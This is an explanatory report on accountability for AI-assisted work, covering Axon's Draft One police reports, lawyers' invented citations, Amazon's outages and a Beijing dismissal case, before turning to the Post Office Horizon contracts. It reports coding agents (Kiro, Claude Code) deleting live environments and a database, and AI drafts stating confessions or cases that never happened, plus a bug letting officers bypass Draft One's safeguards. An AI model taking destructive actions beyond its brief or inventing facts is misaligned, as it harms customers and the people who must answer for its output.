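| Incident limits | On for felonies and arrests | Stops officers from generating drafts for the chosen incidents |
| Planted errors | Optional | Adds absurd sentences that the officer must remove before using the text |
| Minimum edits | Optional | Requires or recommends changes to 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words |
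| Acknowledgement | Axon's standard wording | Makes the officer type her name under a statement, which the department can rewrite |
| Original draft | Not kept | Saves the AI's first version if the department turns the setting on |

One of Axon's sample planted errors is about a spy network of highly trained squirrels. An officer who removes it must have looked at the page, but she could have found it by skimming.

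The editing requirement is also easy to meet without checking any facts. In a 400-word draft, a 10% threshold means changing 40 words, and moving words, deleting them or filling in a placeholder all count. The officer could meet the threshold without touching the sentence about the jacket. Axon is building a feature that learns each agency's preferred style from past reports, so that drafts need fewer manual edits. That would save officers tedious work but give them fewer reasons to reread a sentence.

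The safeguards do not always apply. An officer using Axon's evidence system can copy up to half of a draft, 250 characters at a time, before having to sign anything. Axon also told the police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

### What the officer promises

The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, and the police in Lake Havasu City, Arizona, require officers to disclose at the end of a report that they used Draft One. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained the standard statement through public records requests. In it, the officer acknowledges that Draft One generated the report from a recording, and confirms that she reviewed the report and made any necessary edits. She also says that she believes it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events"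 and that she is "willing to testify to the accuracy of this report". Axon's current default statement is nearly the same, except that the officer now says she reviewed the report "in detail".

The officer promises that the text matches her "recollection", not that her memory is right, and only she can know whether it matches. But a draft based on a transcript can contain far more than she remembers, such as the exact order in which four people spoke. In comments reported in Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) worries that such detail, written in an authoritative tone, could make AI-assisted reports seem superior to what people write. An officer who reads the draft before recording her own account may also find it hard to separate what she remembers from what she has just read.

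The officer does not promise to pay anyone in the statement, but Axon's audit log records the officer's typed name as a signature on a "liability disclosure" and keeps the statement's full text.

An officer who signs a false report puts her career at greater risk than her savings. American prosecutors must give the defence evidence that undermines the credibility of their own witnesses. If they conclude that an officer signed a false report, they may have to disclose that finding whenever she testifies, and some offices stop calling such officers as witnesses. As for damages, the law professor Joanna Schwartz found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that officers in 44 large jurisdictions had paid 0.02% of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases between 2006 and 2011, and that their employers had paid almost all the rest.

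### The draft that Axon did not keep

In July 2025 EFF published an investigation into Draft One. It had asked dozens of police agencies for records and obtained AI-assisted reports, emails, purchasing documents, policies, training slides, usage logs and screenshots of settings. EFF found that the software did not keep the AI's original draft once an officer had copied the text into her report and closed the window, and that no log showed which sentences the AI had written.

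Axon designed Draft One not to store drafts, which defence lawyers could ask for. At a roundtable about the product, the company's senior principal product manager for generative AI said the last thing Axon wanted was to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors.

Departments could not always tell which reports had involved AI. Palm Beach County found more than 3,000 from about four months because a clerk could search for the words "Draft One" in the acknowledgement. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, did not require the acknowledgement and told EFF that they could not produce a list. Axon tracked the use of Draft One internally, so it had records that some departments lacked, and it exported the data for Frederick when the department asked for help.

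EFF opposes all AI-written police reports, which may have influenced its conclusions. But its finding about the drafts is reliable because a manager at Axon confirmed it.

Axon defends Draft One by saying that the officer remains responsible for the report. Another Axon director at the roundtable compared the tool to a word processor, saying that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report while rewriting it. In its guide, Axon tells users that careful review is "YOUR responsibility". Some police agencies take the same view. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* makes staff responsible for the contents of any report they generate, with or without AI.

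Axon has a point, because a report would be worthless as evidence if the officer could disown any sentence in it. But as EFF argues, the comparison to a word processor fails because a word processor does not supply the account of what happened. A Draft One report contains text from both the software and the officer, and only the officer has to testify.

Jay Stanley of the ACLU argues in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2026) that a company selling several police technologies has an incentive to keep its own products out of reports or to make them look good. If an officer fires a Taser and it fails, for example, Taser's manufacturer also supplies the first draft of her account. Stanley does not claim to have found a distorted report, but an officer reading one draft at a time would struggle to detect a slight bias in the wording.

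### How a missing draft cuts both ways

Suppose the jacket case goes to trial, and the defence plays a recording that clearly shows the man admitted nothing. The officer believes that the software wrote the sentence and she overlooked it, but she cannot prove this without the draft. Running the audio through Draft One again may produce different wording, particularly if Axon has updated the model. The court has a report of a confession that never happened, written in the first person above her name, and a log entry showing that she signed for it. A jury could reasonably suspect her of inventing the confession.

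Now suppose that the officer did make up the admission. The draft said only that the man responded "yeah", and she changed this to "admitted". When the defence confronts her, she can blame the AI. EFF warned in December 2025 that an officer whose testimony contradicts her report could point to the passage and say "the AI wrote that".

This excuse would not clear her completely, because she also signed a statement that she had reviewed the text and that it matched her recollection. But it would reduce the accusation from lying to careless reading, which is far less serious. Perjury generally requires proof that the person knew the statement was false. The original draft might have provided that proof by showing that she wrote the word "admitted."

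In both situations, the body-camera recording can show that the report is wrong, but not who introduced the error. An honest officer probably loses more than a dishonest one when the draft is missing, because it was the best evidence in her favour.

### What the laws now require

Utah was the first American state to regulate police reports written with AI. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect in May 2025. It requires every law enforcement agency to have a policy on generative AI, and every report written with its help to contain a disclaimer. The report's author must also certify that they have read it and checked it for accuracy. The policy must state that violations may lead to discipline. The law does not require agencies to keep the AI's draft.

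California went further with *Penal Code section 13663*, in force since 1 January 2026. A report written with AI must name the program and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to verify that she reviewed the contents and that the facts are "true and correct". The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI used.

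An officer who signs a report in California attests to more than one who signs in Palm Beach County. She can honestly say that a report matches her memory even if her memory is wrong, but "true and correct" covers the facts themselves, including those she learned only from the transcript. CNA's *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (2026), a guide from an American research organisation, interprets this requirement as preserving the officer's responsibility.

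In return, the law gives her some protection. The retained draft lets her show what the AI wrote. The law also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement, so a defence lawyer cannot simply treat each correction as a change in her story. Without that rule, officers would have a reason not to correct the AI's text.

When California passed the law, EFF pointed out that it would create major problems for police who used Draft One, because the product kept no record of who wrote what. Axon then announced an option to retain original drafts from December 2025, citing new legislation. The option is available only in the United States and is off by default. Axon says this avoids storing drafts before agencies have updated their policies. In a state with no retention rule, a department that leaves the option off still has no original draft to produce.

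Even when a department turns the option on, the system saves the AI's first version but not the officer's later edits or the notes she typed or dictated beforehand. The audit log shows only whether she supplied any notes. If the saved draft says "He admitted taking the jacket", the model may have misread the "yeah", or the officer may have stated in her notes that he confessed. She can clear herself with the draft only if the log shows that she added nothing. Axon could fix this by storing the notes with the draft, but it invites officers to treat them as an informal memo for their eyes only.

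A Utah bill, the Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have made each agency publish which safeguard settings it required, which it left off and which its staff could bypass. The public could then have seen how much checking supported the certifications. According to *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), from the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, the Senate passed the bill 28 to 0 in February. The House returned it in March and the Senate filed it, so it did not become law.

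### Prosecutors who refuse the drafts

Prosecutors can also refuse AI-assisted reports. In September 2024 the prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept any narrative written with AI help. *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025), by Fair and Just Prosecution, an organisation that works with elected prosecutors, describes this as the first such public refusal in the country. The office had "legitimate concerns about some of the products on the market now" but hoped that police could rely on AI-written reports in the near future. EFF was still citing the refusal in December 2025.

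The refusal means officers do not have to vouch for text they did not write, but they lose any time Draft One would have saved. EFF describes the evidence on time savings as mixed, with some agencies enthusiastic and others seeing no benefit.

Elsewhere, prosecutors have issued warnings as more police use AI to draft reports. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) found that a small but growing number of the state's departments had adopted such tools, and that the Wayne County prosecutor was urging caution. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reported that the Maricopa County Attorney's Office in Arizona emailed police agencies in November about disclosing AI in their narratives. With disclosure, prosecutors know which reports to examine more closely, but someone still has to compare them with the recordings.

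### Lawyers who file invented cases

Lawyers also sign documents that AI has helped to write, and courts have had little sympathy for those who fail to check them. The leading English decision is *Ayinde v Haringey*, from June 2025. A barrister at the very start of her career was representing a homeless man in a housing challenge against his local council, and she filed written arguments that cited five cases that did not exist. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's wasted costs. She denied using generative AI to draft the document. The High Court did not accept her explanation and concluded that she had either invented the citations deliberately or used AI and then denied it.

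The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they must answer for a trainee's work. In a second case decided at the same time, a solicitor had filed a witness statement containing legal research by his client. Of the 45 authorities cited in the case, 18 did not exist.

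This duty is easier to defend than the officer's because the check is simple. The National Archives publishes English judgments online for free. At three minutes per citation, the solicitor could have looked up all 45 in a little over two hours, and the first few missing cases would have been enough warning. Confirming that a real case supports the argument takes longer, but the lawyer can read the judgment. Opposing lawyers can also check the citations. In a statement published by YubaNet, a local news site in California, a prosecutor's office acknowledged that it had corrected two further filings after opposing counsel found citation errors in them.

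To check what the man outside the shop meant by "yeah", the officer has to listen to the recording, if she has access to it, because she can't look up his meaning in a database. If the recording runs for 40 minutes, playing all of it takes that long. She could skip to the important passages, but she would first have to suspect that the draft had got one of them wrong.

The court in *Ayinde* also considered the responsibility of people other than the one who had signed. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt but chose not to start proceedings, partly because she was so junior and because questions remained about who had supervised her and given her the work. It referred her to her regulator and the solicitor responsible for the case to his. The judges called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure lawyers comply with their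 duties when using AI, and warned that in future cases the court would ask whether they had done so.

A similar inquiry into a false police report would begin with the department's settings. Investigators would ask why the officer could not play the recording, if that was the case, and how much time her shift allowed for review. The California law requires the officer to sign the report and the department to keep the first draft, but it does not require the department to answer either question.

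## Coding agents and office tools: blame and dismissal under workplace rules

Doctors, police officers and lawyers sign documents that outsiders can later challenge. Most other people who use AI at work answer mainly to their employer, which writes the rules, judges whether someone broke them and decides the penalty. Amazon publicly blamed an outage involving its own coding tool on "user error". But a court in Beijing made an insurer reinstate an employee it had dismissed for using an AI tool that her managers had recommended.

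### What Kiro did in December 2025

Kiro is Amazon's coding agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out software tasks by writing code and running commands. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, use it on live systems that customers depend on.

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro make changes to one of those systems. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times first reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises its account. Nobody has published the exact task the engineers gave Kiro. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper only that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

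Engineers routinely delete and rebuild test systems because a clean rebuild removes faults that are hard to trace. Doing the same to a live system leaves customers without the service until the rebuild is finished.

Kiro could do this because of its permissions, which AWS assigns in bundles called roles. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The engineer also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required for such a change.

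Amazon responded with an unusually pointed blog post. The two accounts compare as follows.

| Point | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| What went down | A system that customers used | One service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro act without oversight | A misconfigured role, which could cause the same problem with any tool or manual action |
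| Approval | No second person had to approve | Peer review for production access became mandatory afterwards |
| Another outage | Yes, involving the tool Amazon Q Developer | "Entirely false" that a second event affected AWS |

A second outage is disputed. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report* reports that a spokesperson later said the event did happen, but elsewhere in Amazon.

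Both sides agree that an interruption in December affected AWS's cost-tracking service, that Kiro was involved, and that the engineer's permissions were too broad. They also agree that peer review became compulsory only afterwards. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Its rebuttal does not mention the reported plan to delete and recreate the environment.

### Whose error was it?

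Amazon has a fair point about the access role, because a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by typing the wrong command. A narrower role would have stopped both the person and the agent.

But "user error" doesn't specify who made the error or what it was. The person who configured the role may not have been the person who ran Kiro. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, and that users configure which actions it can take. The published accounts do not establish whether the engineer approved the deletion or had set Kiro to proceed without asking. Knowingly approving the deletion of a live environment would be a more serious mistake than letting an agent work on a routine problem without realising that the role's permissions were too broad.

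Amazon also sells Kiro to its cloud customers, so it has a commercial reason to blame a person. The case only partly resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, because the published accounts mention no discipline and Amazon responded with organisational measures, adding peer review and staff training. The Decoder observes that introducing these measures only afterwards does not fit well with the claim of simple user error.

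"User error" fits another incident from the same period much better. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to update a website. A small set-up mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify the live system and erase it, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". He had removed the safety checks himself by letting the agent make and execute the changes from start to finish. An employee of a large company usually controls much less of the set-up.

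### The sign-off rule that Amazon denies

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a document prepared for a 10 March meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, acknowledged in a note obtained by CNBC that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the website.

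The Financial Times also reported that a new rule at Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off on any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated this as fact. But Amazon told Fortune that less senior engineers did not need such a sign-off (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*), and said in a second blog post that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

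The denial is specific and should count for more than the earlier headlines, though the two accounts may be partly compatible. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary programme covering about 335 critical retail systems. If Amazon required extra approval for every change to those systems, the requirement would have covered AI-assisted changes without being a rule about AI.

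By Amazon's account, only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. To catch the mistake, the engineer would have had to know that the wiki was outdated or test the advice against the actual system. It is reasonable to expect such a test before a risky change. But keeping the wiki current was the company's job, and Amazon conceded that its systems had allowed the team's error to have a "broader impact than it should have".

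### What the senior engineer would be signing

Software engineers reviewed their colleagues' code long before AI. This review is useful because a senior engineer often has information about the system that neither the model nor a junior colleague has, and can run tests as well as read the code. A sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes causes trouble mostly because there are so many changes to review.

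Suppose a senior engineer reviews the work of six colleagues, and each submits 500 lines of AI-assisted code a day. Reading all 3,000 lines at 400 lines an hour would take seven and a half hours, her whole working day. If she has only two hours, she can either rush through 25 lines a minute or leave nearly three-quarters of the code unread, and her name goes on all of it either way.

One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were relying on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". David Loker of CodeRabbit, a code-review company, described a change that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the firm's own systems. A quick review might have let it through, and it would have taken down the database. CodeRabbit profits from such worries, but the example is plausible. As with the omission in a medical note, a reviewer could not have found the fault from the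 text alone, without knowing the firm's systems.

Nolan also cites a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said fixing AI output took up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, but they also let each junior engineer produce more code, so the total reviewing work may not have fallen.

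Managers must also accept the reviewer's rejection of a change, even when they want the feature released that afternoon. She needs to know which changes involved AI, and she depends on her colleagues to tell her. If she lacks these things, the rule moves the blame for a bad change from the junior engineer to her, while the managers who chose the tool and set the deadline avoid blame.

A narrower rule would give her less to review. In the December incident, a second person would have had to look at one proposed action, the deletion of a live environment, and could have refused it in seconds. People can review a handful of dangerous actions well, but not thousands of lines of code a day. A company that wants protection against bad deletions gets more of it from tighter permissions, which work even when the reviewer is tired.

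### Pressure to use the tools

An engineer who distrusts a coding agent could avoid blame for its errors by not using it, if the employer allows it. Amazon limited that choice. In November 2025, the company told engineers in an internal memo to stop adopting outside AI coding tools and use Kiro, according to People Matters. It had also set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week, the Miami Herald reports.

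Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, relays a Financial Times report that some Amazon employees were running the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a usage leaderboard. Amazon had told them that the figures would not affect performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching anyway, and one spoke of "so much pressure" to use the tools. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, which probably made its assurance about reviews harder to believe.

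Amazon has since eased its pressure on staff to use AI. It withdrew a leaderboard called KiroRank, which it described as an informal tracker made by a group of employees, and Treadwell asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Amazon also let staff use more agents, including Claude Code, though Futurism reports that the company claims 83% of its engineers use Kiro.

The accounts of pressure come from a few anonymous employees, none of whom describes a penalty for refusing. The target is firmer evidence of pressure. An employer that sets one has chosen to have more AI output to check, so it should expect to make time for the checking.

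Employers in China encourage AI use too. Workers' Daily's *Who Is Responsible When Employees' AI-Assisted Work Goes Wrong?* (2026) interviewed a programmer in Hubei whose company gives staff a monthly allowance for AI use and reimburses any spending above it. A woman who works in publishing in Beijing said her department expects older employees to learn the tools too. A bank employee in Beijing described a more careful approach, with approved models, training, a written list of permitted uses and inspections. The insurer in the Beijing case had encouraged AI use without such written rules.

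### Dismissed for uploading a spreadsheet

Ms Wu handled compliance inspections and risk checks in the legal department of an insurance company in Beijing. In July 2024 she uploaded a spreadsheet to an outside AI platform to analyse the data and make slides. A month later the company dismissed her for a serious breach of its rules and withheld her bonuses. The Chaoyang District People's Court disclosed its decision on 13 October 2026.

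The charge concerned data security. Nobody accused her of relying on a wrong answer from the AI.

The insurer's case had some basis. Ms Wu was a compliance specialist who had signed confidentiality agreements and attended information security training, so the insurer argued that she had a stricter duty than ordinary staff. It added that the platform collected and kept users' data to improve its models, which created a serious risk of a leak. Ms Wu replied that her managers had recommended the tool, that she had compiled the table herself and that it contained no core secrets.

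In *Dismissed for Using AI to Help with Office Work* (Hu, 2026), the presiding judge, Chai Xu, described the file as an Excel summary. It listed possible problems at the company in a few words each, without details, and drew on material that her job entitled Ms Wu to see.

Voice of China's *Employee Dismissed for Using AI at Work* (2026) gives the court's three reasons for its decision. First, the company's rules applied only to intentional breaches, and Ms Wu had been trying to do her job better, with a tool her managers recommended. Second, none of the rules clearly banned outside AI tools, and the company had given no training on them, so it could not decide afterwards that she had broken a rule. Third, the company could not prove that the table was confidential or that anything had leaked. The platform's general practice of retaining data was not enough to show a serious breach.

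An arbitration panel had ruled for Ms Wu, and both sides had taken the dispute to court. The court cancelled the dismissal, ordered the insurer to continue her contract and awarded her a little over 46,000 yuan (roughly $6,500) in lost wages, bonuses and other sums. The insurer appealed and lost, according to CCTV News's *Dismissed After Uploading a Data Table to an AI Platform* (2026). The public learned of the case more than two years after the upload.

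The finding on intent depended on the insurer's own wording, so another company could avoid it by writing a rule that also covers carelessness. The reasoning about notice and training would be harder to avoid by rewording a rule. He Ping, a law professor quoted by Workers' Daily, argues more generally that an employer that has not warned staff in advance cannot punish them afterwards. In He's view, an employer must adopt its AI rules through the staff consultation that Chinese law requires, publish them and train staff before treating an upload alone as a serious breach. Zhou Yuan, another legal academic, objects to employers making employees alone bear the risk created by gaps in management.

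A dismissal over a wrong output would raise different problems. The insurer failed partly because it could show no loss, whereas an employer whose client received an invented figure may have an easily documented loss. Chinese law also separately allows dismissal for serious neglect of duty that causes major damage, and an employer could use this ground without citing a rule about AI. Zhou warns that an employee who passes on a hallucination without reviewing it might be dismissed on this ground. But Zhou also wants official guidance to help courts distinguish the risk built into a tool the employer provided from an employee's careless review.

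### When discipline is fair

Chai told Hu that an employer can lawfully dismiss an employee for a serious breach of rules only if the employee was at fault, the conduct broke a clear rule, and it caused actual damage or a major risk of it. Lapointe, the Canadian employment lawyer, gives a similar standard and adds in Canadian HR Reporter that an employer's policy should cover what information staff can enter and what happens after a mistake. She opposes automatic suspension or dismissal for a given error because the employee's conduct matters more than the size of the damage.

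A clerk who skims a quote and misses a $50 mistake is as careless as one who misses a $500,000 mistake the same way, but the second clerk is far more likely to lose their job.

Workers also have to be able to follow a review rule. The senior engineer with two hours to review 3,000 lines will break "Check all AI output" every day, because she can't check everything and the rule doesn't specify what to skip. If her employer knows this and disciplines her only when something fails, the rule becomes a way to choose whom to blame. A usable rule would specify which changes need a full review and allow enough time for it.

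An employer can discover during the investigation that the worker had no real chance to catch the error. Under the long-standing English test from *British Home Stores v Burchell*, an employer that dismisses someone for misconduct must genuinely believe in the person's guilt, on reasonable grounds, after a reasonable investigation. For an AI error, a reasonable investigation should cover the prompts, the logs and the time available, and whether a manager had recommended the tool or colleagues had been working the same way without complaint. An investigator of the Kiro outage would also need to find out who had configured the role.

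The law firm DAC Beachcroft warns that a misconduct dismissal can be unfair if the manager relied on generative AI to assess guilt, since the law expects people to make the decision. An employment tribunal would probably also get to see the manager's prompts and the AI's replies.

None of this protects a worker who ignores a clear and workable rule. Now that AWS requires peer review for production access, an engineer who deliberately bypassed it and ran an agent on a live system could hardly complain about being disciplined. Lapointe takes the same view of staff who put confidential information into an AI tool against their employer's policy: "They knew the rule, they broke the rule."

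Some errors are so obvious that missing them is good evidence that nobody checked. In October 2026, according to Workers' Daily, a reader found, in the middle of a printed novel, what appeared to be a chatbot's offer to adjust a few more sentences. The same month, a publisher withdrew a set of popular science books over a picture of a shrimp with two heads. An editor who was responsible for reading those pages and had time to do so would have little defence. The defence would be stronger if the publisher had told the editor to approve a hundred AI-generated pictures in one morning.

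How much these standards protect workers depends on where they live. In most American states, a private employer can dismiss an employee for an AI error even if it had no clear rule, provided no training and did not investigate, unless a contract or union agreement provides otherwise or the real reason is unlawful, such as discrimination. An AWS engineer in Seattle could lose their job over an incident like the one in December and have no claim like the one Ms Wu won.

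## The Post Office contract: answerable for a computer's figures

The British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system with no AI in it, in its branches in about 2000. The Post Office made the people who ran those branches pay for shortages that Horizon showed, although they could not inspect the system. A court then ruled in full on whether their contracts allowed this, which makes the case unusually useful for judging similar terms about AI.

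Ms Wu's employer tried to take away her job. The Post Office ended people's livelihoods and also demanded money from them, sometimes tens of thousands of pounds.

### An independent business on fixed terms

Subpostmasters are self-employed and run local Post Office branches, often inside their own shops. The contract calls a subpostmaster "an agent and not an employee" of the state-owned Post Office, and their pay depends on how much business the branch does. Many subpostmasters invested heavily in buying or leasing the premises, and some lived above the shop.

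In *Judgment (No.3) “Common Issues”* (2019), usually cited as *Bates v Post Office (No 3)*, Mr Justice Fraser put an incoming subpostmaster's ability to influence the contract at "precisely zero". Alan Bates was one of about 550 claimants, nearly all current or former subpostmasters. The court used six of their cases to settle 23 legal questions that affected the whole group.

### How a shortfall appeared

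The terminals in a branch sent a record of every sale, deposit and payment to a central data centre, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. At the end of each trading period (a week at first, later four or five weeks), the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the Post Office told the subpostmaster to make up the difference, known as a shortfall.

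Many shortfalls start with a mistake at the counter. If someone takes a £30 deposit and records it as £300, the branch ends the period £270 short. In other cases, an assistant may have stolen money, or the software may have made an error and no money is missing. The subpostmaster saw the same kind of figure in each case. The Post Office could also change a branch's records by issuing a "transaction correction", sometimes after the period had closed. Subpostmasters had to accept the correction unless they could prove it wrong.

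Subpostmasters knew what had happened at the counter, and they could print limited reports for 42 or 60 days. They could not see data passing between the Post Office and its clients, such as Camelot, which then ran the National Lottery. Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, could obtain more information about a branch's transactions than either the subpostmaster or the Post Office, and it charged the Post Office for data after an initial number of requests. Subpostmasters had been able to investigate discrepancies themselves when the accounts were on paper, but Fraser found that Horizon limited their ability to do so.

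Horizon also had no option for disputing a figure. A subpostmaster had to accept the account before the branch could continue trading into the next period. Anyone who disagreed could phone a helpline, but still had to pay the disputed amount or "settle centrally", which the Post Office treated as a debt to be paid later.

Under a Post Office flow chart from 2012–13, if a subpostmaster called to blame the system but could not give the day and time of the fault, staff were to say that they could take the matter no further. Subpostmasters usually discovered shortfalls only at the end of a period, after weeks of transactions, so they could rarely give the day and time. The judge saw no evidence that any subpostmaster had ever convinced the Post Office that a bug in Horizon had caused a shortfall.

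Mrs Stubbs, one of the six lead claimants, had 27 years' experience in her branch. She phoned the helpline about her shortfalls many times before an operator asked whether she wanted to report "a dispute", which she thought she had been doing all along. The Post Office had promised her MP a full investigation. The judge concluded that this apparently consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit" (judgment published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025).

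### What the contracts said about losses

The Post Office used its older contract from 1994, when branches still kept their accounts on paper. Section 12, clause 5 made subpostmasters "strictly responsible" for the safe custody of cash and stock, so they were liable even if they had done nothing wrong. Clause 12, which covered losses more generally, made them responsible for losses that resulted from their own "negligence, carelessness or error", and for "losses of all kinds" that their assistants caused.

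When the Post Office introduced Horizon, it left both clauses unchanged but revised the operating manual, which subpostmasters had to follow, to require them to do their accounts on the new system. Their duty to make good losses stayed the same, but they were less able to find out what had caused the losses, so part of the burden of errors shifted to them. An employer can shift the burden in the same way by adding an AI tool to a job whose handbook already makes staff responsible for accurate work.

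A newer contract, in use from 2011, went much further by making subpostmasters "fully liable" for any loss of cash or stock, "however this occurs" (part 2, paragraph 4.1). The only exception was for losses from crimes by outsiders that the subpostmaster could not have prevented or reduced by taking reasonable care or following security procedures. Another clause made subpostmasters reimburse the Post Office on demand for losses and legal costs resulting from any breach of the contract. Failing to pay a shortfall was a breach, so they could also owe the Post Office's legal costs of recovering it.

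Fraser held that clause 12 of the older contract made subpostmasters liable only for losses caused by fault. He applied the same standard to losses caused by assistants, since it made no sense for a subpostmaster to carry more risk when an assistant was at the till. The newer clause made subpostmasters liable even without fault, because its words were clear and a court may not rewrite a contract just because it is a bad bargain. But the Post Office still had to show an actual loss, and a wrong figure produced by a bug is not a loss.

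The Post Office adopted the wider clause about a decade after subpostmasters say they began to suffer unexplained shortfalls. The judge thought it perhaps too cynical to suggest a connection, but said he could not entirely rule one out.

### Who had to prove the cause

The Post Office conceded that clause 12 did not cover a shortfall that Horizon had created. But it wanted the court to presume that shortfalls came from the branch, so that a subpostmaster who blamed the software would have to prove it. It argued that subpostmasters controlled their branches, that losses do not normally arise without somebody's mistake, and that only the people in the branch could know what had gone wrong there.

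Fraser found this reasoning circular. The Post Office said the clause excluded errors by Horizon, but it effectively denied that such errors occurred and used the clause to collect whatever Horizon showed. He reasoned instead from the wording that if a clause makes someone responsible for losses caused by carelessness, the party claiming the money has to prove that carelessness caused the loss.

He then compared the work each side would have to do. A subpostmaster would have to go through every transaction from the period while running the branch, without the data held by the Post Office's clients. The Post Office had whole departments for this work and could compare its records with its clients'. It also prosecuted subpostmasters for theft and false accounting, which required proving dishonesty to the criminal standard, so it had to be able to show how a loss had occurred.

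The strict clause on safe custody survived this analysis. Subpostmasters held the keys to the safe and controlled access to it, so the clause put the risk of losing its contents on the person best placed to prevent the loss. Morgan Lewis recommends the same principle for contracts between companies.

### The account as a sign-off

The Post Office also relied on agency law. An agent who handles a principal's money must account for it, and courts usually hold the agent to the accounts they submit unless the agent can prove a mistake. Figures that both sides have agreed become a "settled account", which courts generally will not reopen. These rules make sense when the agent keeps the books, knows what went into them and is free to leave out any item they do not accept.

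According to the Post Office, a subpostmaster who submitted a Branch Trading Statement, the account at the end of a trading period, was bound by it in the same way. Submitting the statement was much like signing off on an AI draft, because software supplied the figures and a person had to answer for them. But a subpostmaster could not remove a disputed sum from the statement, whereas a doctor can correct an AI scribe's note before signing it.

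Fraser accepted that subpostmasters had a duty to account, but he held that it came from the express terms of their contracts, which required them to use Horizon. Because subpostmasters had to accept disputed items on Horizon, a statement containing £3,000 of them looked the same as one the subpostmaster agreed with. He held that a statement was not a settled account if the subpostmaster had reported a problem to the helpline during or at the end of the period it covered. Such a subpostmaster had also not deliberately submitted a false account, so a court could not presume the facts against them on that ground.

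The caller did not need to use any particular phrase. The judge added that even if subpostmasters did have to prove a statement wrong, evidence that they had contacted the helpline would be enough.

This reasoning is less helpful to someone who submitted the figures without telling anyone about their doubts. If a worker has to approve an AI output they object to, a dated message telling a manager so could matter a great deal later.

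The Post Office also relied on a case it had won in 2007 against Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire. It had sued him for about £25,800. Castleton, who represented himself, argued that Horizon had created the shortfall and no money was missing. A specialist from Fujitsu testified that she had found no evidence of a problem with Horizon. The judge in that case let Castleton show that a few other subpostmasters had complained, but refused to examine the facts of their complaints because that would have meant "a trial within a trial". He found it "inescapable" that Horizon had been working properly in all material respects.

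Fraser declined to follow that decision. As far as he could tell, nobody had explained to the earlier judge that Horizon had no separate way to dispute an item, and Castleton had admitted the account. The two cases also show how much harder it is to challenge a system alone. Castleton faced his own branch's figures and the testimony of Fujitsu's witness, while the group of 550 could show that the same thing had happened in many branches.

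### Good faith and a system that works

English law has no general duty of good faith in commercial contracts, but courts recognise one in some "relational" contracts, which are usually long-term and depend on trust and cooperation. Fraser listed nine typical features, including close communication and a large investment by one side, and found all nine in the subpostmasters' contracts. Both parties therefore had to avoid conduct that reasonable and honest people would regard as "commercially unacceptable". Fraser did not rely on the subpostmasters' weak bargaining position to reach this finding.

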